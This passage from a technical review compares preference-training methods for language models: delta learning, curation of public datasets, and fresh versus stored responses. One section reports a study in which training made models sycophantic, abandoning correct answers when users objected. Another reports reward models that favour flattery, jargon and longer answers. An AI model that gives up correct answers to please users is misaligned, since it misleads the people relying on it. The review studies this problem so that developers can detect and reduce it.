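
On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen responses from low to best quality added 10.7 points, while degrading the rejected ones from high to worst added 2.9. The differences were smaller on other tests. As the chosen responses improved, the GSM8K and instruction-following scores on UltraFeedback dipped at the medium level and rose by only about a point overall, although the paper describes scores rising steadily on every benchmark.

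Improving the chosen responses while keeping the rejected ones the same also widens the gap between them. To separate the two effects, Pan and colleagues built six more datasets from UltraFeedback, controlling both the average reward score of the chosen responses and the average gap.

| Dataset | Chosen score | Gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality, large gap | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
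| Same chosen responses, smaller gap | −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| High quality, small gap | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| Same chosen responses, larger gap | −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| Low quality, large gap | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| Low quality, small gap | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

Improving the chosen responses added 8.7 points when the gap was held near 3.5 and 7.1 points when it was held near 1.4. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen responses identical added only 1.4 and 0.8 points. The paper also attributes gains of 3.0 to 4.6 points to a wider gap, but the chosen responses in those comparisons differ in quality too.

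None of the gaps was small. If the reward score behaves like a Bradley-Terry reward, even a gap of 1.34 means a judge would prefer the chosen response 79% of the time. The experiment therefore can't show what happens as the gap approaches zero, where the formula leaves the reference policy unchanged.

Plain SFT on the best UltraFeedback responses reached 35.8%, almost as high as DPO's 36.5%. When the chosen responses are much better than the model's own, imitation can produce most of the improvement in chat. The new information comes from the models that wrote those responses and from the reward model that ranked them.

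### Learning from two weak models

Geng and colleagues tested whether DPO can help when imitation can't. In a small experiment, they defined quality as the number of bold section headings in an answer. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote 5.9 headings on average. SFT on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. Reversing the preferences reduced the average to 1.1.

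They then tried the idea on Tülu 3 8B SFT, the model that Pan and colleagues used. For each prompt, a small model wrote the chosen response and an even smaller one from the same family wrote the rejected response. Scores are averages over 11 benchmarks, and Tülu 3 8B SFT scored 57.2 before this training.

| Preference pairs | Chosen writer's own score | Tülu after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
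| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

The original Tülu 3 data used responses from much larger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgements. Training on the Qwen 3B pairs matched the results of training on that data without using either.

However, some teachers were stronger on individual benchmarks than their averages suggest. Qwen 3B scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, about twice Tülu's 31.2, so Tülu's rise to 42.6 may be partly imitation. The instruction-following result is more convincing because Tülu already outscored Qwen 3B before training, 71.3 to 64.0, and still improved to 78.6.

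These pairs contain new responses from two small models. The larger model's response is assumed to be better, with no judgement of the individual pair. GPT-4o agreed with this assumption on 80.5% of the Qwen 3B pairs, and using GPT-4o's labels instead gave a slightly lower average, 62.9.

### When errors cancel

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the result for logistic regression. The student and both teachers are linear classifiers, and the strength of each is its cosine similarity with the correct classifier: $\alpha_0$ for the student, $\alpha_c$ for the stronger teacher and $\alpha_r$ for the weaker one. Training moves the student towards the first teacher's labels and away from the second's. With suitable settings, the student very probably improves if

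$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\langle e_0,e_\Delta\rangle>0.$$

Here $e_0$ is the part of the student's direction perpendicular to the correct direction, and $e_\Delta$ is the perpendicular part of the difference between the teachers' directions.

Suppose the similarities are 0.8 for the student and 0.5 and 0.4 for the teachers, which makes them right about 80%, 67% and 63% of the time. The condition holds if the overlap $\langle e_0,e_\Delta\rangle$ is below 0.045. With 10,000 dimensions, unrelated errors would typically overlap by less than 0.01, so two teachers that are worse than the student can still improve it. The guarantee fails if the difference between the teachers points strongly towards mistakes the student already makes.

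### How far the two findings conflict

Geng and colleagues trained Tülu on responses from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Performance rose with the average gap between the paired models' ratings until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off. Pan and colleagues found that widening the gap had a small effect, which fits this plateau, since all their gaps may already have been large enough.

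Geng and colleagues found little further benefit from chosen responses that are better than the student's own, while Pan and colleagues found a large one. Much of this difference probably comes from the benchmarks they used. Pan and colleagues' gains were largest on AlpacaEval, which is only one of the 11 benchmarks in Geng and colleagues' average.

Strong chosen responses don't guarantee an improvement either. Tülu got worse when it was trained to prefer the 72B model's responses over those of the 32B or 14B model. The chosen and rejected responses both became less likely during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that Tülu was learning to avoid good answers. Developers therefore need to check the contrast within pairs as well as the quality of the chosen responses.

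### Olmo 3's use of delta learning

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI first replaced the models that wrote the responses for the previous generation of Olmo with stronger ones. This brought no improvement, probably because all the responses had become too good to contrast with one another. Restoring the contrast produced significantly better results than the old data, and combining GPT-judged pairs with delta-learning pairs worked better still.

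The final dataset in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) includes 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. GPT-4.1 selected another 125,000 pairs from the responses of 23 models, and 10,000 were multi-turn conversations.

Pan and colleagues' formula applies to the delta-learning pairs because one model generated all the preferred answers and a smaller model generated all the rejected ones. The implicit reward is the log ratio of the two models' probabilities for an answer, plus a constant, so training rewards any trait that is more common in the larger model's answers, whether or not it improves them. Blank and colleagues studied one such trait, a form of sycophancy in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. They asked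 1,000 factual questions that every model answered correctly, then objected in 11 ways. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

Qwen3-32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels reduced it to 0.6%. Across 15 models trained on pairs from different writers, the log ratio of the two writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

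The pairs look harmless. Only 11 contain a factual correction by the user, and none of these shows the model giving in. When exactly one response endorsed a user's false premise, that response was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. Deleting up to 60,000 pairs that a detection method linked to sycophancy did not reduce it. Six other preference losses, including KTO, ORPO and SimPO, produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO.

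Changing which models wrote the responses worked better. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as training on the full dataset. Tülu 3's official DPO stage, which used only judged pairs from many models, slightly reduced sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues rewrote those pairs with the two Qwen models, the rate rose to more than double the SFT level. In these experiments, which covered one kind of sycophancy in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, the problem came from which models wrote the responses, and neither a new loss nor filtering fixed it.

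### Style as a shortcut

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, explain how a fixed pair of writers can also weaken ordinary learning. If the chosen writer uses some feature, such as bullet points, with probability $p_c$ and the rejected writer with probability $p_r$, that feature alone identifies the chosen response with accuracy

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|.$$

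Suppose one writer supplies the preferred responses and another supplies the rejected ones. If a feature appears in 90% of the first writer's responses and 30% of the second's, it predicts which response is preferred with 80% accuracy. More data from the same two writers doesn't reduce that accuracy. If many writers supply the responses and a judge chooses between them, the feature appears in both preferred and rejected responses and predicts the preference less well, unless it tends to accompany quality.

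One experiment regenerated the responses in a preference dataset made for a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model. The original data, selected from many models' responses by GPT-style judging, raised the model's average on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. When one model wrote all the chosen responses and another wrote all the rejected ones, training on the data lowered the benchmark average by a mean of 0.14 points. Qwen3-4B's chosen responses were longer than Qwen3-0.6B's rejected ones 82% of the time, compared with 55% for chosen responses in the original data. On mathematics prompts, a simple classifier could perfectly separate the chosen and rejected responses in one dataset by formatting alone.

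This conflicts with Geng and colleagues' success. Student size doesn't explain the conflict, because Curci and colleagues saw the same weakness in models of up to 8 billion parameters. The papers used different pairs of models to write the responses, which may explain it. Curci and colleagues' evidence that style causes the shortfall is indirect, because they did not remove the stylistic differences and retrain. Drawing responses from nine models, using benchmark scores instead of a judge, improved the average for three of four students. For Gemma 2 2B, the gain over the starting model grew from 0.82 to 2.00 points, still well below the gain from judged data.

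### Curating public datasets

A developer can also select from existing pairs. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) annotated five public datasets, using Llama 3.3 70B to label each prompt's task, difficulty and quality, and a separate reward model to score both responses. In four of the datasets, the reward model's ranking matched the stored label on only 70% to 80% of the pairs. The labels on the other 20% to 30% aren't necessarily wrong, because the reward model makes mistakes and some pairs are nearly tied.

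For the first mixture, UltraMix, Djuhera and colleagues kept well-written prompts that were not very easy and on which the reward model agreed with the label. They dropped pairs whose chosen response had a low score. Training on UltraMix gave good results on truthfulness but worse results than TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets, on code and instruction following. They then added 17,000 mathematics and code pairs and 3,000 pairs for general instructions and reasoning. The table shows averages over 14 benchmarks.

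| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| UltraMix, 170,000 pairs | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| UltraMix, 187,000 pairs | 55.36 | 61.62 |
| UltraMix, 190,000 pairs | 56.04 | 62.05 |

The final mixture is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and also beat it on six other models, by 1.1 to 1.9 points. Most of Llama's improvement came from the 20,000 added pairs, some of which a stricter quality filter had excluded. Djuhera and colleagues chose these pairs after seeing which benchmarks lagged, then tested on the same benchmarks, so the gain on new tasks may be smaller.

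UltraMix contains no new responses, but it does more than reweight existing data. It combines examples from five datasets and selects them using the judgements of a reward model and a 70-billion-parameter language model.

### Selection that depends on the model

*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead selects pairs by how training on them affects the model. The method starts from an influence score, the inner product between a pair's gradient and the average gradient on held-out pairs. A high score means that training on the pair should also reduce the held-out loss. Pairs with middling scores helped most. Training on low-scoring pairs taught the model the wrong preferences, and training on high-scoring pairs led it to overfit a narrow part of the data.

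Computing exact scores for 5,000 pairs took about ten hours with a 1-billion-parameter model, so the researchers use two faster measures. One is the difference between a pair's loss under the current model and under a copy trained on the held-out pairs. The other is the pair's implicit reward margin. The method keeps pairs in the middle range of both measures and takes five minutes on the same data. The table shows win rates against the SFT model on AlpacaEval after DPO on UltraFeedback.

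| Training pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.4 | 63.9 |
| Random 64% | 75.9 | 64.1 |
| 64% selected by a reward model | 83.8 | 69.4 |
| 64% selected by the new method | 87.1 | 71.5 |
| Pairs that the method dropped | 61.2 | 58.3 |

The paper's average gain of 13.58% is relative. For Llama, the mean win rate over four test sets rose 8.8 points, from 77.8% to 86.6%. The selected pairs overlapped more between models of the same family than between models of different families, as expected if a pair's value depends partly on the model.

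Like filtering by CHES, this is essentially a loss-level change. The held-out pairs come from the same stored dataset, and the only outside information is GPT-4's existing scores, which were used to balance the split. The held-out pairs also share the dataset's biases, so the method cannot detect a bias that is present in both the training and held-out pairs.

### Rewriting the prompts

Some preference pairs are poor because the prompt is ambiguous or unanswerable. Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, repair such prompts before building pairs. The model in training writes two responses, and a reward model scores them. If the lower score is below a threshold, GPT-4o grades the prompt on seven qualities, such as clarity and completeness, and rewrites it. The model in training then responds again. After at most three rounds, the reward model labels the pair.

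In an experiment on 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts, improving the prompts raised Llama 3 8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 11.90% to 18.78% with DPO and from 15.90% to 20.30% with SimPO. Mistral 7B gained only 1.65 and 0.57 points, respectively. Improving the responses instead left Llama's win rate at 11.81%, and discarding weak examples lowered it to 9.00%.

The new information comes from GPT-4o's rewriting, the model's fresh responses and the reward model's labels. The labels matter a good deal, since Llama's gain under DPO shrank from 6.9 points to 2.2 when a different reward model labelled the pairs. Human reviewers found that only 88.4% of the rewritten prompts kept the original task, so some of the benefit may come from asking different questions. Each rewrite costs about $0.0026, or $83 for one pass over all 32,000 prompts.

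### Counterfactual pairs against flattery, jargon and vagueness

Developers can also write pairs that target a known bias. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues did this for reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025). They first had GPT-4o produce versions of the same answer with more or less of one feature, such as jargon or flattery, and asked three people to compare each pair. On average across five features, the reward models' choice differed from the majority's 39.4% of the time.

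To correct this, they took stored pairs in which neither response had the feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected one, keeping the original chosen response as the preferred one. After further training on these pairs, average disagreement fell to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
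|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Lists and other structure | +4.7 |
| Flattery and agreement | +3.8 |

GPT-4o writes the new text, and nobody compares the new pairs. Each label combines the original human preference with the researchers' decision that the added feature is undesirable. Training on these pairs works if the feature makes answers worse, but it can overcorrect. People often like lists, and the reward models already preferred lists about as often as people did, so training against lists moved the models away from human preferences.

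The rise for flattery is harder to interpret. Before the correction, the reward models preferred flattering answers slightly less often than people did, and the correction widened that difference. The reward models therefore got worse at matching these raters. They may still have improved if the raters were too easily flattered, but that can't be judged by measuring agreement with them.

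## Experiments that train on the model's own fresh responses

Most of the experiments above used a dataset that was complete before training began. In online training, a judge instead compares new responses from the current policy. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* proves an exponential theoretical advantage for such training. In experiments, fresh responses usually help, but stored ones have worked better for some models.

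### One loss with stored or fresh responses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, trained policies with the IPO loss in two ways that differed only in where the responses came from. They first trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on human comparisons, treated its preferences as the ground truth, and used it to relabel the original pairs. Offline policies trained directly on those pairs. For online training, they used the same pairs to train a proxy preference model, which then judged fresh responses from the policy. The policies and the proxy each had 770 million parameters.

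Both methods therefore started from the same judgements, but the online policies were trained on less reliable labels because the proxy sometimes disagreed with the golden model.

The four tasks were summarising Reddit posts and responding to prompts from Anthropic's helpful dialogues, its harmless dialogues, and Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models side by side. The golden model scored each policy by its win rate against a strong fixed policy. Tang and colleagues plotted this win rate against the KL divergence from the SFT model to compare policies that had moved equally far from it, though this does not equalise compute.

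Both online and offline training showed over-optimisation. At the same divergence, online training generally did better, and it reached a higher peak on all four tasks. The difference in peaks was larger for summaries and helpful dialogue than for the other two. Tang and colleagues varied the learning rate, β and training length for the offline runs but used one fixed setting online, so a lack of tuning probably doesn't explain why offline training did worse.

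### Five explanations for the gap

Online training might outperform offline training because it covers more varied responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, since the same starting weights receive the same updates. But when one or two batches were missing, the learning curves diverged drastically.

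They then trained a new policy on the same recorded prompts, responses and labels, but in random order. It did little better than a policy trained on ordinary stored data, so coverage alone couldn't explain the gap with online training. Performance fell only when the order was heavily shuffled. On Chatbot Arena, however, training on the fully shuffled data came much closer to online training.

Poor stored responses were another possible cause. To test this, the researchers sampled both responses in each pair from the final online policy and had the golden model label them. Offline training on these much better responses raised the win rate only slightly above the SFT model's. Pan and colleagues found that improving the chosen responses helped a great deal, but their rejected responses were much worse than the chosen ones, whereas here one strong policy generated both. A similar problem arose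 in Tülu's training on pairs from two strong Qwen models.

The third explanation was that offline policies are worse at telling good responses from bad. As classifiers, they peaked at about 70% accuracy, while the proxy reached 70% to 90% on its training data. But the policies that classified better did not generate better responses. Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the stored pairs correctly, while online policies, which wrote better responses, ranked slightly fewer than half correctly. Among the offline runs, accuracy correlated little with win rate. No policy ranked pairs of its own responses significantly better than chance.

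To test whether the contrastive loss caused the gap between online and offline training, Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with SFT on the winner of each pair. Online training still did better on two of three tasks, but on Chatbot Arena offline training did as well or slightly better. With SFT, training on a shuffled recording of the online data worked about as well as online training. The order of the data therefore mattered for IPO but hardly at all for SFT, so the value of a fresh stream of data depends partly on the loss.

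Finally, they trained policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters. On two of three tasks, the larger policies did nearly as well with the shuffled recording as with online training. The gap between online training and ordinary stored data shrank much more slowly as the policies grew.

One change to the stored data did help offline training, which worked better when the SFT model had written at least one response in each pair than when two later versions of the policy had written both. The original pairs already had this advantage, because the researchers had fine-tuned the SFT model on both responses in every pair. Their offline baseline was therefore roughly on-policy at the start, which makes online training's lead over it more impressive.

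The models were small and old, and the researchers fine-tuned them on responses of up to 128 tokens. They did not test generalisation to new prompts, and they used a preference model in place of people throughout. The experiment is strong evidence that fresh sampling can matter when the human judgements stay the same, but the size of the gap may be different in newer models.

### How often to refresh

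*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* repeats the comparison with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and varies the number of steps between refreshes. In its offline runs, the starting model generated all the responses before training, so the data were on-policy at first and became off-policy as the model changed.

For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and each DPO pair contained one correct and one incorrect attempt. For chat, a reward model scored responses to 1,000 real user prompts, and the best and worst responses to each prompt formed a pair. The researchers also tested GRPO. The table shows accuracy on two mathematics tests and the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and ArenaHard scores from a GPT-4o judge. The mathematics and chat columns come from separately trained models.

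| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| DPO, no refresh | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | unstable | unstable |
| DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, every 5 steps | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| DPO, every step | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, every step | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

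On mathematics, refreshing every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing at every step. On chat, refreshing every 10 steps achieved nearly all of the AlpacaEval gain. On ArenaHard, it scored 7.4 points lower than refreshing at every step, but the gap was only 0.7 points with an older GPT-4 judge. This tolerance for slightly stale data is consistent with Tang and colleagues' results from light shuffling.

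In the mathematics experiments, the semi-online and online DPO runs used fresh responses and also updated the reference policy, which the offline run kept fixed. Updating the reference policy lets the model move further from its starting point for the same penalty, so fresh responses may not account for the whole five-point gain on Math500. In the chat experiments, all the runs kept the reference policy fixed, and the gain over offline DPO was 23 points on AlpacaEval.

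Over 1,500 training steps, refreshing every 10 steps means copying the weights to the generator 150 times instead of 1,500. The generator can also write all the responses for the next 10 steps in parallel, without waiting for new weights. The paper argues that this should speed up training but doesn't measure by how much. Training with a 100-step interval, however, was too unstable to use. At 32 prompts per step, that interval covers about three passes through the 1,000 chat prompts.

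Fresh responses made some loss changes unnecessary. Adding an SFT term did not help on mathematics, because the chosen responses were not losing much probability without it. Using every combination of correct and incorrect attempts, or adding the GRPO loss to DPO's, made no substantial difference.

But online training can damage abilities that the judge does not reward. Online DPO on chat prompts alone cut accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both kinds of prompt, each with its own judge, gave 57.3% on Math500 and raised the AlpacaEval score to 65.6%. Chat responses also grew longer because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores, and the researchers had to adjust for length when choosing which version of the model to keep.

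### Models that learned more from stored responses

In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained several models with DPO for two rounds, each using either stored or fresh responses. The stored pairs came from UltraFeedback. Before each fresh round, the current model wrote two responses to every prompt in the stored data. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, labelled both the stored and the fresh pairs. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

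| Training data | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B SFT | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Stored | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Fresh | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Stored, then stored | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Stored, then fresh | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Fresh, then stored | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Fresh, then fresh | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama 3, which had already been through preference training, always learned more from its own responses. Zephyr, which had received only SFT, gained more than twice as much from stored responses as from fresh ones in the first round. After that round, training on fresh responses added 12.5 points, while further training on stored responses added only 3.0. Phi-2, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Pythia 6.9B did better with stored responses every time, but their scores never reached 10%, and many of the differences between those scores are small.

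Sun and colleagues explain the pattern with two stages. In the first, "preference injection", a model doesn't yet produce the kind of response the judge rewards, and diverse data help it most. In the second, "preference fine-tuning", it already produces such responses and benefits from high-quality data.

One experiment trained Zephyr on pairs of responses written by Llama 3. GPT-4 Turbo preferred Llama's responses to UltraFeedback's chosen ones 58.8% of the time, but the two responses in each Llama pair were more alike than those in UltraFeedback's pairs. In the first round of training, the Llama pairs added only 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. After a first round on UltraFeedback, a second round on Llama pairs added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more UltraFeedback pairs. A second round on Zephyr's own responses added 12.5 points, although the raw win rate was almost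 the same as with the Llama pairs, at about 37%.

This result supports the idea that what the model needs changes, but "diversity" is an imprecise name for what Sun and colleagues measured, which was the gap between the two responses' log probabilities. The result also fits delta learning, in which a weak model benefits from a clear contrast within each pair.

A developer can estimate the stage before training. For each of 2,000 prompts, the judge compares two responses from the current model with two from the stored data, pairing every fresh response with every stored one. Under this method, the developer uses fresh data if the model's responses win more than half of the comparisons. Before training, Llama's responses won 62%, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. The check takes about 3% as much compute as one pass of DPO through the full dataset.

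With DPO, it picked the better data for 14 of the 15 starting points across the five models. It failed for Zephyr after a fresh round, when Zephyr's responses won 58% of comparisons but stored data still helped more. The small judge may have overrated Zephyr's responses, because GPT-4 Turbo preferred them only 46% of the time when it compared them with just the chosen stored responses and controlled for length.

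The stage depends on the dataset and the judge as well as the model. The same model could be in the second stage relative to a mediocre dataset and in the first relative to an excellent one, and a different judge could also change its stage. The loss also matters. When Llama moved from stored to fresh responses, its win rate fell from 28.9% to 12.7% with SLiC, while the same sequence with DPO ended at 40.6%.

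### Fresh responses that nobody judges

One form of online DPO always uses stored responses as the chosen ones and responses generated by the current policy as the rejected ones, without a judge comparing them. Pan and colleagues prove that training this way is almost the same as SFT on the chosen responses.

When the policy equals the reference policy, DPO's gradient weight is one-half, and the average gradient for a prompt is

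$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_w}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]\Big),$$

where $\pi_w$ is again the distribution of chosen responses. The second expectation is always zero, because probabilities add up to one:

$$\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=0.$$

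Only the SFT gradient remains at first. Later in training, if β is small, the main addition is a weak KL penalty. In an experiment that trained Tülu 3 8B SFT on UltraFeedback, this form of online DPO scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8% for plain SFT on the same chosen responses. With Open Assistant 2 as the training data, the scores were 19.0% and 18.7%.

The result changes if a judge selects among the fresh responses. Pan and colleagues generated several responses from the model, selected some to serve as rejected responses, and mixed these into the stored UltraFeedback data. A 10% share of fresh data raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen responses were high-quality, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Doubling the share to 20% brought no further gain in either case. Accuracy on GSM8K also improved slightly, but the TruthfulQA score fell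 by about two points with the high-quality chosen responses.

Pan and colleagues conclude that fresh responses can build on good chosen responses but can't make up for poor ones. This conclusion applies to mixtures in which only the rejected responses are fresh. Sun and colleagues' Llama runs, in which both the chosen and rejected responses were fresh in every pair, produced larger gains. Pan and colleagues' experiment also doesn't show which share of fresh responses is best, because they didn't test shares above 20%, citing reports that too much on-policy data makes training unstable.

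### An agent trained on one batch of its own attempts

Fresh sampling is especially slow and expensive for agents that search the web, since every attempt involves many searches and page visits. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that 50 steps of GRPO for a research agent with 8 billion parameters cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes.

OffSeeker is a research agent based on Qwen3-8B and trained without online reinforcement learning. It first learned to imitate 33,000 successful research attempts by proprietary models. The resulting SFT model then made several attempts at each task, and a strong language model scored them. Pairing the two best attempts at each task with the two worst gave about 21,000 pairs for DPO after filtering. The table compares OffSeeker with WebExplorer, an agent of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning.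 The first five benchmarks mainly test web research, and the last, Humanity's Last Exam, consists of difficult academic questions.

| Benchmark | OffSeeker, SFT | OffSeeker, DPO | WebExplorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp, Chinese | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp, English | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |
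| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |

Each agent leads on three benchmarks. The teams used different training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of online training. Comparing the same agent's scores before and after reinforcement learning is more informative, and the changes vary widely. The 30-billion-parameter WebSailor-v2 improved from 28.3% to 44.1% on the Chinese version of BrowseComp, while the 9-billion-parameter DeepDive fell from 15.7% to 15.1%. OffSeeker is good evidence that an agent can become competitive without online training, but it leaves open whether online training would have improved it further.

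OffSeeker's own SFT model wrote the responses used for DPO, so they were on-policy when DPO began, like the offline data in the refresh experiments. DPO itself needed no web searches, but collecting the data did. At Zhou and colleagues' price of $1 per 1,000 searches and their average of 11.2 tool calls per task, 33,000 attempts would cost about $370 if every call were a search, roughly the price of the 50 GRPO steps. However, other developers can reuse the stored attempts without paying for the searches.

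### Choosing between stored and fresh responses

Some early studies found online reinforcement learning essential, while others got good results from stored pairs or even SFT. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) tries to explain the disagreement. It groups on-policy sampling with "negative gradients", the part of a loss such as DPO's that lowers the probability of rejected responses, and describes both as mode-seeking. Imitation spreads probability over all the examples, while a mode-seeking method can shift it away from most of them and onto the highest-scoring responses. Fresh sampling should therefore matter most when the best responses lie outside the stored data. Discussing that paper, Tang and colleagues note that online training showed no clear gain when the reward model's highest-scoring responses were already within the range of the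 stored data.

Stored responses are a poorer substitute for fresh ones when a different model wrote them. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, trained EuroLLM-9B with DPO on its own responses and improved it in 10 of 14 settings. With responses from aya-3B, scores rose by at most 1.7 points and often stayed flat or fell slightly. The paper attributes the difference to which model wrote the responses rather than to their quality. But aya-3B is much smaller, so its responses may also have been worse.

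Rafailov and colleagues address this mismatch by running SFT on the chosen responses before DPO, which can help. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), DPO converged slowly on pairs collected for another family of image-and-text models, and starting with SFT made training more stable. But SFT also teaches the model any faults in the chosen responses.

Fresh responses can't help with a task that the model fails on every attempt. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes online preference training as mainly reshaping existing behaviour, because it depends on what the model already produces. In the mathematics runs with Llama 3.1, training skipped any problem on which all attempts were wrong, because there was no correct one to choose. A stored solution from a person or a stronger model can supply the missing correct response. Stored responses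 can also help weak models such as Phi-2, whose own responses are rarely better.

The judge also has to stay accurate on responses unlike those it learned from. In Tang and colleagues' online runs, the proxy judge agreed less with the golden model as the policy moved away from the original pairs.

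## Which part of online training does the work

Online training can add three things at once: samples from the current policy, a separate reward model that scores them, and new judgements of those samples. Tang and colleagues' online runs had the first two and beat offline training without new human judgements. Several later studies add or remove one of the three at a time.

### Fresh samples without labels

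HyPO (hybrid preference optimisation), the method that Song and colleagues built after their coverage proofs, adds only the samples. It applies the DPO loss to the stored pairs and uses fresh responses to estimate the KL divergence from the reference policy, so training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

At each step, the current policy answers a batch of prompts, and nobody labels the answers. The gradient of the KL term is

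$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right],$$

so a sampled response loses probability if it has risen above its reference probability, and the push grows with the log ratio. If training has raised a response from one in a million to 9.5%, its log ratio is about 11.5, and HyPO pushes it down hard as soon as a sample contains it. DPO alone would never see that response.

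Song and colleagues tested HyPO on summaries of Reddit posts. With a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the win rate was 44.4% under DPO and 50.5% under HyPO, and the KL divergence was 69 under DPO and 49 under HyPO. With the 1.4-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate from DPO's 42.2% to 46.4% and reduced the divergence from 45 to 27. In a chat experiment that trained only the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. DPO lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, from 8.10 to 7.75, while after HyPO it was 8.09.

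Unlabelled samples can therefore help by limiting drift. A larger β also limits drift, so better tuning of DPO might have produced part of the gain. HyPO still performed worse than PPO, so limiting drift is probably only part of what online training provides.

### Why a reward model should add nothing

PPO also has a reward model, but one trained on the same pairs as DPO adds no information. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, base this point on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which states that processing a dataset cannot increase what it reveals about its source. Training a reward model only processes the pairs, and sampling from the policy creates new text but no new human preferences.

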